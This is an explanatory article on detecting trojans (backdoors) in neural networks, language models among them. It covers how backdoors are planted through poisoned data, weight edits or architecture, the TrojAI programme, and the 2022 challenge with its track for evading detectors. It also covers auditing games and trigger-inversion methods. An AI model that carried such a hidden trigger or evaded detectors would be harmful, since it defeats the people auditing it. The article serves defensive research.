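# Trojan detection: testing detectors on deliberately poisoned neural networks

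## What a trojan in a neural network is, and what a detector has to decide

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The triggered behaviour is called the payload. On every other input, the network works as its users expect. Researchers call the planting "poisoning" because the usual method is to add altered examples to the training data. Trojan detection is the attempt to tell a poisoned network from a clean one without knowing the trigger. To test how well detection works, one group of researchers poisons networks on purpose and another group examines them.

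The standard example is a traffic-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever there is a yellow square on it. The square is the trigger and the wrong label is the payload. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built this classifier and described each step in *BadNets* (2017).

### How the trojan gets in

The researchers started with an ordinary object-detection network and a public set of 8,612 images of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. For each image they wanted to poison, they made a copy with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit", added them to the training set and trained the network. Training adjusts a network's weights (its numerical parameters) until the outputs match the labels. To match the labels on the altered copies, this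 network had to base its classification on the square.

The poisoned network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

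The averages hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose a little. A customer might have noticed the drop by comparing the network with an otherwise identical one trained without poisoned data, but would have had no reason to complain with only the delivered network and a target for overall accuracy.

Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020), in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, say the same attack needs just a few additional stop signs. Measurements on other systems suggest this is about right. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, poisoned face-recognition systems with around 50 images in a training set of about 600,000, and the payload appeared on more than 90% of triggered inputs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a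 Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly changed, although the largest training set was more than forty times the size of the smallest.

A trigger should rarely appear in ordinary inputs. According to the documentation of TrojAI, a US government programme that tests trojan detectors, if yellow squares were common on stop signs, the trojan would activate during testing and be revealed. The attacker also benefits from being able to control when the trigger appears. The trigger can be an everyday object. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), published by IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind TrojAI, describes a hypothetical classifier of soldiers and civilians that labels anyone with a military patch as a civilian. In a language model,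 the trigger may be an inserted word, a random string, a writing style or a syntactic pattern, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). Some attackers use whole topics or circumstances.

### Origins

Before the yellow square example, Geigel (2013) published a proof of concept for a "neural network Trojan", which combined a compromised dataset with modified program code. The attacker encoded a malicious payload in the network's weights, and one specific input caused the program to interpret that data as the payload. This attack was closer to conventional malware than to an attack that makes a network misread a traffic sign.

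The present meaning dates from 2017, when Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues published within months of each other, each assuming a different kind of attacker. In *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over the trained network. In Chen and colleagues' paper, the attacker only contributes a few images to the training data, and has no access to the model, no knowledge of its architecture, and no view of the rest of the data. One of their triggers was a particular pair of reading glasses, which let whoever wore it pass as a person of the attacker's choice. A different pair had no effect.

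### Data, weights, architecture

Attackers most often put a trojan into a network's weights by poisoning its training data, but an attacker who already has a trained network can edit the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes BadEdit, a method for editing language models this way. BadEdit needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. It barely affects ordinary performance, and the payload often appears on nearly every triggered input.

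A trojan can also sit in the architecture, the plan of layers and connections that exists before any training. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a connection from the input image to a late layer of an image classifier. The connection carries roughly zero for ordinary images, but when a small checkerboard appears in the corner, it carries a value large enough to overwhelm what the other layers have computed. No learned weight takes part in recognising the checkerboard, so retraining does not remove the trojan. They confirmed this by wiping the weights of three poisoned networks and training them again on photographs of faces. Retraining removed the trojans from the two networks that had them in their weights, but the third, which had its trojan in the architecture, still dropped to chance accuracy whenever the checkerboard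 appeared.

Although this kind of trojan is durable, anyone who reads the network's definition can see the extra connection. Reese and colleagues left architectural trojans aside because a buyer can compare the definition with the published one. That comparison works less well for novel designs than for well-known ones. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark yet includes detailed annotations of such trojans. Research on detection has concentrated on the weights, which can't be read the way a definition can.

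### What there is to inspect

A defender can look for a trojan before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment. Before training, the defender can search the dataset. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes one way to do this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The method groups training examples by how a network represents them internally, in the hope that the poisoned ones form their own cluster. After deployment, the defender can screen incoming inputs. A method called STRIP superimposes other images on each new one and measures how uncertain the prediction becomes. If the prediction hardly changes, a trigger may be overriding the rest of the image.

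Trojan detection in the narrower sense works between these two, on the finished model, because many people who use a network did not train it and cannot see what went into it. Gu and colleagues considered two such users, one who pays a contractor to train a network and one who downloads a network and adapts it. Adapting a network does not reliably remove a trojan. When they retrained the last layers of a poisoned classifier of American traffic signs on clean Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

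Downloaders now get even less information about training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on openness, likewise found them most opaque about data. Even full disclosure would be of limited help, because nobody can check a billion examples by hand.

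### Why ordinary testing misses it

A test set measures how a network behaves on the inputs its users expect, and a trojan barely changes that behavior. A tester would have to find the trigger by luck to see the payload.

For a language model, we can calculate how hard it is to find the trigger by chance. These models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 of them. If the trigger is two tokens in a fixed order, there are 50,000 × 50,000, or 2.5 billion, possibilities. A tester who tries a thousand prompts a second would need 29 days to try them all. With three tokens there are 125 trillion possibilities, and the same tester would need almost 4,000 years. These figures assume that one prompt per candidate is enough and that the tester would recognise the payload on sight.

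Sampling text from the model without a prompt is not much better. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes an experiment on a model whose trojan responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled this way, one related to the trojan. It asked about the title of the fourth book, but lacked the obsessive tone that the trigger requires. This is one model and one trojan, but it suggests that very little of a model's ordinary output comes close to the trigger.

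### Three questions, and how to score the answers

A trojan detector may report one of three things. It may report only that the sign classifier is probably poisoned. It may report the payload, which is that something makes the classifier mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Or it may produce the trigger, which is the yellow square. The first is enough for a customer who can send the network back. The payload shows the customer how much harm to expect, and anyone who has the trigger can confirm the finding by trying it on the network.

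Answering one of these questions does not always answer the others. A classifier that examines a model's weights may decide whether it is trojaned without giving any clue to the trigger, and an auditor may work out a model's hidden behavior without discovering what triggers it.

Even deciding only whether a network is poisoned can be difficult. A network that keeps misreading one kind of sign may be poisoned or just badly trained. An attacker can also fool a clean network with adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training. From outside, a patch that exploits a clean network's weakness looks very much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues tried to make their test models accurate and robust enough that these cases would not be confused with poisoning, but false positives (clean models that a detector flags as poisoned) remained a major issue.

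Two numbers describe the trojan itself, and an attacker wants both to be high. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the network gets right, which was 89.3% in the same case.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The detector gives every model a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three poisoned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a poisoned model with a clean one, and the poisoned model scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives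 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

The AUROC measures how well a detector ranks models, but it doesn't determine the threshold for calling one poisoned. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example misses one poisoned model and flags one clean one. How much false alarms matter depends on how common trojans are. Roughly half the models in the TrojAI test sets were poisoned, whereas Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild. A detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and flags 5% of clean ones does respectably on a balanced test, but if one model in a thousand is poisoned, it raises about fifty false alarms for every poisoned model.

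### What the defender has to work with

Results also depend on what the defender has in hand. The possibilities are easiest to see with the sign classifier.

| The defender has | What this allows |
|---|---|
| The weights | Computing statistics on the parameters, following internal activity and searching for triggers with gradients. Without the weights, the defender can only submit images and read the answers. |
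| Clean data | Pasting candidate triggers onto ordinary photographs of signs to see whether the label flips. |
| A reference model believed clean | Subtracting one set of weights from the other, so that only the changes remain. |
| Example poisoned models | Training a classifier to tell poisoned networks from clean ones. |
| Knowledge of the feared payload | Searching only for inputs that produce it. |

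Sign classifiers and language models differ in the last row. With three kinds of sign, there are six ways to mistake one for another, and a defender can try them all. A language model can produce any text, so a defender who has no particular payload in mind has no comparable list of outputs to try.

Detectors need very different parts of this table. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses only the weights of a fine-tuned model (one that someone has trained further for a particular use). It doesn't run the model, and it needs no data or example poisoned models. By contrast, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes an earlier detector that subtracts a reference model's weights and then relies on a classifier trained on labelled clean and poisoned models. NIST notes that one detector of this type requires its user to train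 thousands of such models. The trojans in these examples also have to resemble the one the user is trying to detect. A high AUROC from a detector trained on a hundred networks by the same poisoner is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a single model downloaded from an unknown source.

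## Tests in which one team poisons models and another detects them

To measure how often a detector is right, someone has to know which models are poisoned, and the surest way to know is to plant the trojans. By the end of 2019, at least two groups had taken up this idea: an interpretability team at OpenAI, and IARPA, which had announced TrojAI that February.

### The auditing game

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a game that Olah's team at OpenAI used to measure its progress in interpretability, which means working out what a network has learned by studying its internals. One researcher modifies a network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher receives only the modified network and has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the images the network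 gets wrong.

The team banned those images because it wanted tools that catch problems reliably, and a researcher could come across a misclassified dog by luck. Olah hoped that tools good enough to win against an opponent would also catch flaws that nobody had planted. Hubinger added that this would hold only if the network was not itself trying to deceive the tools. Olah commented under the post that it described his views accurately. A later reviewer, Daniel Filan, wanted to know how often the auditors had succeeded, which the post does not include.

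In *Automating Auditing*, Hubinger (2021) proposed a three-player version of this test for language models. The judge writes a specification of how the model should behave, which can be as loose as completing text the way an average person on the internet would. The attacker trains a new model, fine-tunes an existing one or edits weights by hand, aiming for the worst violation of the specification that the auditor will miss. The auditor has to describe what is wrong with the model, and can examine its internals but not the training data or the original model. The judge, who knows what the attacker did, scores the description.

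Hubinger imagined three rounds of the game. In one, the attacker fine-tunes a model on media from one side of politics. The auditor reports only that the model brings up politics too often, so the judge gives a medium-low score. In another, the attacker teaches the model false facts about national capitals, and the auditor earns a high score by finding the errors in the part of the network that stores facts. In a third, the attacker removes every mention of transformer language models (the kind in general use today) from the training data. The auditor reports that the model doesn't know the word "transformer", although it can explain BERT, a well-known transformer. The attacker had meant to remove more than that, but the auditor scores well for correctly describing what the attacker achieved.

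The rule on what the auditor may do was the hardest to settle. Hubinger would let the auditor run the model on any input, because interpretability tools should be judged against ordinary testing. The attacker then has to find a violation that ordinary testing misses. If that is too difficult, the judge can restrict the auditor to text from one source, such as Reddit, and the attacker can hide the behaviour in situations that never come up in that text.

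False positives are a problem here, as they are in trojan detection. Language models have many faults, and an auditor may report a real one that the attacker did not introduce. This is more likely when the specification is loose, because every model violates a loose specification somewhere.

Hubinger's main argument for the game was that it measures what he called worst-case transparency. Most interpretability research starts with whatever part of the network a tool happens to reveal and explains that part well, but an auditor has to work on the part the attacker chose. An auditor's failures are also useful because they identify a concrete kind of attack that current auditors cannot find.

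In Trojan detection tests, the detector usually gives each model a score instead of a written description. Nobody has to judge prose, so the organisers can run the detector on thousands of models, but they learn less from each one.

### How a test runs

The organisers first train networks for the same task, some on clean data and some on data with triggers. They try to keep everything else the same, because a detector can use any other difference to tell the two groups apart. If the poisoned networks had all trained for an hour longer than the clean ones, for example, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the effects of the extra training, without having learned anything about trojans.

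The starting point of training also affects how hard detection is. When an organiser trains each network from scratch, with its own random initial weights, even two clean networks end up with very different weights. When an organiser instead fine-tunes many copies of one public model, the weights change little, and a detector can examine those small changes for anything odd. Reese and colleagues write that this made detection significantly easier, and that TrojAI trained from scratch wherever it had the resources to. It lacked the resources to do so for large language models.

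Next, the organisers check that each trojan works. A network that failed to learn its trigger behaves like a clean network but counts as poisoned, so a detector that classifies it as clean is marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The organisers therefore measure the attack success rate and the clean accuracy, and discard networks that fall short. TrojAI had 28,235 models left over, more than it used. Some had missed the accuracy criteria and others were spares.

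A trigger can also work too broadly. Suppose the organisers want a network to mistake one kind of traffic sign for another when the sign has a red polygon on it. If the polygon appears only on that kind of sign during training, the network may learn to give any sign with a red polygon the wrong label. TrojAI's organisers often put the polygon on other signs too, with the correct labels, so that the network had to learn to respond to the polygon only on the intended kind of sign.

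The organisers then divide the networks into a training set, which detector builders receive with the answers, and a test set, whose answers the organisers keep. Teams can still learn about the test set through repeated attempts, because they can adjust their detectors after each score and keep the changes that helped. TrojAI accepted a new submission roughly every 12 hours. Its organisers also kept a third group of networks, the holdout set, which teams could not practise on, to see how far teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.

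Finally, the detector examines the test networks one at a time and gives each a score, usually its estimate of the probability that the network is poisoned. The organisers compare these scores with their record of which networks were poisoned.

### TrojAI

IARPA designed TrojAI for a buyer who has paid someone else to train a model and wants software to inspect it on delivery. The programme began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added more kinds of model and work on removing trojans. IARPA paid several research teams to build detectors, and anyone else could enter through a public leaderboard. A team at NIST ran the tests with help from other institutions.

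The organisers decided against take-home tests, in which teams receive the test networks and send back answers, as in many machine learning competitions. First, a team with the networks on its own computers could intervene by hand, or even have people solve the problem, but the test was meant to show whether software could do it. Second, people could learn about the trojans by looking at a network's inputs and outputs, which the buyer in TrojAI's scenario would not be doing.

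Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with the program and everything it needs to run, and uploaded it to Google Drive. NIST's system checked for new submissions about every ten minutes. It copied each container to a virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from the rest of the system), cut off its network access and ran it on the hidden networks. Without network access, the detector could not send out the test set or receive outside help. The isolation also protected NIST, which was running outside code on government hardware.

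The arrangement was difficult for the teams because their code had to run unattended on someone else's machine, and research code often works only when its author is there to fix problems. NIST provided a template and a small practice server for catching errors. For official results, the container also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of similar models, so that it would still be useful after the round ended.

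TrojAI produced 19,264 models for 27 datasets, and about half of the models had trojans. Two of the datasets were for testing trojan removal, and the other 25 were for testing detection. The following counts come from Reese and colleagues' list of datasets.

| Kind of model | Datasets | Models | Example of a trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text models for one task, such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 | A word or short phrase changes the answer |
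| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 | A coloured polygon on a sign changes its class |
| Security classifiers | 6 | 2,568 | Certain feature values make a malicious PDF pass as harmless |
| Game and navigation agents | 4 | 1,912 | A cross of lava squares makes the agent head for the lava |
| Object detectors | 2 | 918 | A patch on a zebra makes the detector overlook it |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement to its answer |

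Large language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, make up about 1% of the programme's models but a quarter of its 3,259 gigabytes. The programme therefore provides much better evidence about small classifiers than about the models that now worry people most.

The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training networks and 100 test networks, all image classifiers. Each artificial image showed a traffic sign pasted onto a street scene, and the trigger was a polygon. In later image rounds, some polygons worked only on one class of sign, only in one part of the image or only in one colour, and a network could have up to four triggers. The organisers also used colour filters like Instagram's, which change the whole image instead of adding the small patch that many detectors search for.

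The trojans in language models were at first too easy to detect. One trigger, the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", appeared so often during poisoning that the model completed it whenever a prompt ended in "mercury". A detector could find the trigger by looking for suspiciously confident completions, without learning much about trojans in general. The organisers then built a trojan whose payload changed the content of the answer. When the trigger phrase appeared in a question, the model answered correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. The model generated advertisements that were not in its training data, so a detector could no longer look for one fixed response.

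The organisers also gave teams fewer labelled examples over time. The sentiment round of March 2021 had 1,656 training models, while the round a month later had 48 training models and 480 test models. A language model round in April 2024 had 12 training models. In some rounds, teams got one clean model and one poisoned one. The organisers wanted detectors that a user could adjust to a new kind of model with hardly any examples, which is closer to the situation of someone buying a model.

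They changed the scoring too. At first they ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. If a model is clean, a detector that reports a 50% chance of poisoning gets a penalty of 0.69. The penalty rises to 2.3 at 90% and 6.9 at 99.9%, and is infinite at 100%. A single very confident mistake can therefore add as much penalty as ten answers of 50%.

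Early detectors often gave probabilities on the correct side of 50%, but the probabilities were badly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time on calibration and learned to clip extreme probabilities to avoid the largest cross-entropy penalties. This improved the detectors' scores but not their ability to tell poisoned models from clean ones. TrojAI eventually switched to the AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. A detector that gives every poisoned model a probability of 0.6 and every clean one 0.4 has a perfect AUROC but a mediocre cross-entropy of 0.51.

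To keep false positives down, teams also had to write filters that removed apparent triggers that were really ordinary misclassifications.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

By 2022, published detectors often had AUROCs above 90% on standard trojans. Few people had tried to make trojans hard to detect, so it was unclear whether the detectors were good or the trojans were easy to detect. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and results of a competition on this question at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made submissions.

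The organisers trained 8,000 networks on four standard image collections of handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. Half of the attacks in the detection data used a patch with a random pattern, and the other half blended a random pattern into the whole image. Either trigger made the network give one fixed label, whatever the image showed.

The organisers made the poisoned networks resemble clean ones by fine-tuning clean networks on triggered images, with penalties for becoming unlike the clean networks. They also trained each poisoned network to ignore patterns that were similar to its trigger but not the same. Both steps make the poisoning harder to detect, the first by looking for unusual weights and the second by trying approximate triggers.

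The competition had five tracks. In the detection track, teams had to tell poisoned networks from clean ones. In two analysis tracks, they knew that every network was poisoned and had to predict either the label that the trigger produced or the position and shape of the patch. In the evasion track, teams instead poisoned 200 digit classifiers and tried to get them past three detectors. Each trojan had to work on more than 97% of triggered images. In the final round, teams had to detect trojans planted by a successful method from the evasion track.

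The organisers ran three known detectors as baselines: Neural Cleanse and ABS, which search for a trigger, and MNTD, a classifier trained on how clean and poisoned networks respond to a set of queries. In the evasion track, where a lower score is better, the baseline was the organisers' own method of hiding trojans.

| Track | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 99.98% | 73.7% |
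| Label prediction | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Trigger location | Overlap with the true patch | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Evasion | Highest AUROC among three detectors | 49.3% | 73.9% |
| Final round | AUROC | 100% | 60.3% |

The winning detector's score is close to perfect. If half of the 1,000 test networks were poisoned, it put about 50 of the 250,000 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean network in the wrong order.

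Teams did much worse at locating the trigger. They were scored on the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area the two cover. If the patches are the same size, a score of 28.4% means that about 44% of each overlaps the other. The winning predictions usually overlapped the real patch, whereas MNTD's often missed it completely. A perfect score may be impossible because poisoning sometimes creates extra triggers by accident, though the organisers reduced this problem by training their networks to ignore wrong triggers. The best methods of 2022 could detect poisoning in these networks and identify the payload with near certainty, but could locate the trigger only roughly.

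The evasion scores are harder to interpret because the measure was flawed. The organisers took the highest AUROC among three detectors and rewarded teams for lowering it. But a detector with an AUROC well below 50% can still separate poisoned networks from clean ones. At 10%, it ranks a poisoned network below a clean one nine times out of ten, so reversing its scores gives an AUROC of 90%. Two of the three detectors used fixed rules, and teams could gain by pushing them below 50%. The winning score of 49.3% is close to chance, but it is only the highest of the three AUROCs, and the others may have been far lower. Scoring the distance from 50% in either direction would have removed the incentive.

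After allowing for the flaw, Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning trojans still beat the organisers' own hidden trojans. Results from the third detector, MNTD, support this. The organisers retrained it on each team's submitted networks so that it could learn which direction indicated poisoning, and it still did no better than chance. As far as they knew, nobody had completely fooled MNTD under these conditions before.

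For the final round, the organisers used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, in a new set of 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them poisoned. Two entries, from Di Tang and from a team called IUB, scored 100%, and a third scored 99.7%. Tang had also won the evasion track. The three known detectors scored 60.3%, 49.8% and 49.0%, so the trojans would have seemed practically undetectable to anyone relying on those detectors alone.

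Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan that evades existing detectors is not strongly assured of evading new ones. The final round supports this conclusion well, since within weeks new detectors completely exposed the same trojans that had reduced established methods to near-chance performance.

It is much less clear that a defender could repeat this success on a model from an unknown source. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the organisers gave teams 1,000 labelled networks for the detection track, half of them poisoned. About 250 of the 1,000 would have been digit classifiers. The winners of the detection track and the final round trained classifiers on networks' weights. This approach depends on labelled examples of clean and poisoned networks, which a defender rarely has.

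The final round was a somewhat harder test in this respect. The organisers explained on CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* forum that they provided no training set because they wanted to see how detectors from the earlier round coped with a change. The change was narrow, since the method of planting the trojans was new but the digits and the mix of triggers and target labels were the same as before. The perfect scores show that detectors could carry over from one planting method to another, but they are not evidence about other kinds of trigger or network.

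Labelled examples are only part of the explanation, since MNTD also had them and scored only 63.4% in the detection track. Neural Cleanse, the best of the three at 73.7%, does not learn from labelled networks. The gap between 73.7% and 99.98% therefore comes partly from better methods and partly from more information, and the competition's results don't show how much each contributed. Most winning teams also used different methods for different image collections, which a team can do only if it knows in advance what it will be examining.

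The organisers hid the trojans by fine-tuning networks that started from clean weights. If they did not fine-tune the clean networks in an equivalent way, a detector that examines weights could have scored just as well by picking up traces of the fine-tuning instead of the trojan. Testing detectors on clean networks fine-tuned in the same way, but on images without triggers, would settle this.

### How often an alarm is right

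A detector that does well in tests like these could still raise mostly false alarms on a public collection of models, where trojans are presumably rare.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches a language model for likely triggers. On trojans with a fixed output, it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Suppose, as an illustration, that another detector also catches 88% of poisoned models but flags 5% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 is poisoned. Only about 1.7% of the models it flags would then be poisoned.

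Out of 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the detector catches 88 of them. The other 99,900 are clean, and it flags 4,995 of those. That makes 5,083 alarms, of which 88 are right, or 1.7%. In general, if *d* is the share of poisoned models that the detector catches, *f* the share of clean models that it flags and *p* the share of all models that are poisoned, then

share of alarms that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

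On a balanced test, where *p* is one half, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Its AUROC is the same in both settings because AUROC does not depend on how common trojans are.

Catching more trojans would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 100, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. That share depends almost entirely on how often the detector flags clean models. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag no more than about one clean model in 1,100.

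A scan is still useful even if only 1.7% of the models it flags are poisoned. A flagged model is 17 times as likely to be poisoned as it was before the scan, and a model that passes has only about one chance in 7,900 of being poisoned. The scan's usefulness depends mainly on how much work it takes to check the flagged models. If the detector produces a candidate trigger, as Microsoft's scanner does, the user can try it on the model and dismiss many false alarms quickly. If it produces only a score, the user has 5,083 suspicious models and no obvious way to check them.

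Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms in this test, but the test included only 13 clean models. If the scanner's true false alarm rate is *f*, the probability that it flags none of 13 clean models is (1 − *f*)¹³. This probability is 25% when *f* is 10% and falls to 5% when *f* is about 21%. The test is therefore compatible with any false alarm rate from zero to about 21%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. The scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models, and the usual 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 74% to 96%.

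Larger samples narrow the range, but slowly. A tester needs 59 clean models with no false alarms to bring the upper bound on the false alarm rate down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. The tester needs about 3,400 to bring it down to the rate at which half of the alarms in the example would be right. TrojAI's largest test set had 504 models. If half of them were clean, a detector that flagged none of the clean ones could still have a false alarm rate of 1.2%.

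Small samples also make the AUROC unstable. The test set in TrojAI's language model round of April 2024 had 12 models. If six were poisoned, there were 36 pairs of one poisoned and one clean model, and each pair that a detector ranked in the wrong order lowered its AUROC by almost three percentage points. Two detectors whose scores differ by five points in such a round may be equally good.

All these calculations assume that the test models are a random sample of the models the detector will later check, which they seldom are. Clean models fine-tuned from the same few originals tend to pass or fail together, so 59 of them may provide much less evidence than 59 models from unrelated sources.

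## Reconstructing the trigger in image classifiers

Most detectors that produce a candidate trigger use trigger inversion, a search for an input that reproduces the payload. Image classifiers were the natural starting point because a defender can try every class as the payload. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) names Neural Cleanse as the first method to reconstruct triggers, and many later methods modify it.

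### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on how much of an image has to change before a network gives it a different label. Making a clean network classify every image as a 4 usually takes a large change. If a trojan makes the network classify any image with the trigger as a 4, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works cannot be larger than the trigger. When the trigger is small, the target class therefore needs a much smaller change than the other classes.

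To measure these changes, the defender needs the network's weights and some clean images. Neural Cleanse describes a change by a pattern Δ, which has a colour for each pixel, and a mask *m*, which has a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. The altered version of an image *x* is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ.

Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its colour, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For each class *t*, the method searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

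loss(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

over the clean images. Here *f*(*x*′) is the network's prediction, the loss is high when the prediction is not *t*, and |*m*| is the size of the mask, meaning the sum of its values. The number λ sets how much a large mask counts against a solution. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class *t*.

The search uses gradients, which show how a slight change in each value of the mask and pattern would affect the total. The program repeatedly moves all the values a little in the direction that lowers the total. The mask has fractional values because a mask of only zeros and ones could not change in such small steps.

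After running the search for every class, the defender has a list of mask sizes. The sizes below are invented examples for a network that recognises handwritten digits.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 84 | 62 | 78 | 91 | 14 | 75 | 86 | 71 | 97 | 80 |
| Distance from median | 5 | 17 | 1 | 12 | 65 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 1 |
| Anomaly index | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

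The median mask size is 79, and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that value, is 7.5. One extreme value hardly affects it but would inflate a standard deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation of a normal distribution and gives 11.1. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 11.1. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so here it classifies the network as poisoned, with 4 as the target.

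Wang and colleagues tried this on six poisoned networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for the matching clean networks. But in a poisoned network that recognised 1,283 people, the test also flagged 23 clean classes. This is about what chance would produce, since 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 29 of 1,283 classes. By the same reasoning, a clean ten-class network would have about a one in five chance of a false alarm. None of the clean networks raised one, but there were too few to establish how often false alarms occur.

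The method assumes a small, fixed trigger that sends images of any class to one target. The stop sign trojan from *BadNets* doesn't fit this assumption, because it was planted in only one class of sign. Wang and colleagues suggested running a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, which worked in a test on digits but requires many more searches. Even the basic method took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 faces, or 1.3 hours when most of the searches were stopped early.

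### ABS

This kind of search may find a real feature of the target class instead of the trigger. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) poisoned a network so that it classified any image containing a yellow rectangle as an aeroplane. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding something like a wing.

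ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts from the network's neurons instead of its classes. It runs a clean image through the network, holds all but one of the neurons in a layer at their observed values, and varies the remaining one. If some value of that neuron raises the score of one class far above the others for every available image, the neuron may be part of a trojan. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, ABS searches for a small input pattern that activates the neuron while changing the rest of its layer as little as possible. It then tries the patterns on clean images not used in the search.

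Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 poisoned networks and 144 clean ones, with only one clean image per class. In the poisoned networks, the reconstructed triggers worked on at least 77% of images and usually on all of them. With the same data, Neural Cleanse detected between 7% and 33% of the pixel-based trojans that Liu and colleagues had planted in networks for small images. With all the training data, it detected 60% to 78%.

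ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to produce the payload, and that each target has one trigger, which works on images of any class. It can also raise false alarms. In some clean networks, ABS found a pattern resembling antlers that caused the network to classify up to 80% of images as deer.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from a public collection. In one age classifier, a patch covering at most 6% of the image caused the network to classify 88% of test images as ages 25 to 32, compared with at most 57% for the other 14 age classifiers. They called the network "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", since nobody knew whether it had been poisoned.

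### K-Arm

Searching every pair of classes becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. A network with 1,000 classes requires 999,000 searches, one for each ordered pair, plus 1,000 searches for triggers that work on every class. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of where to search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play next. In K-Arm, each machine is a candidate target class or a pair of source and target classes.

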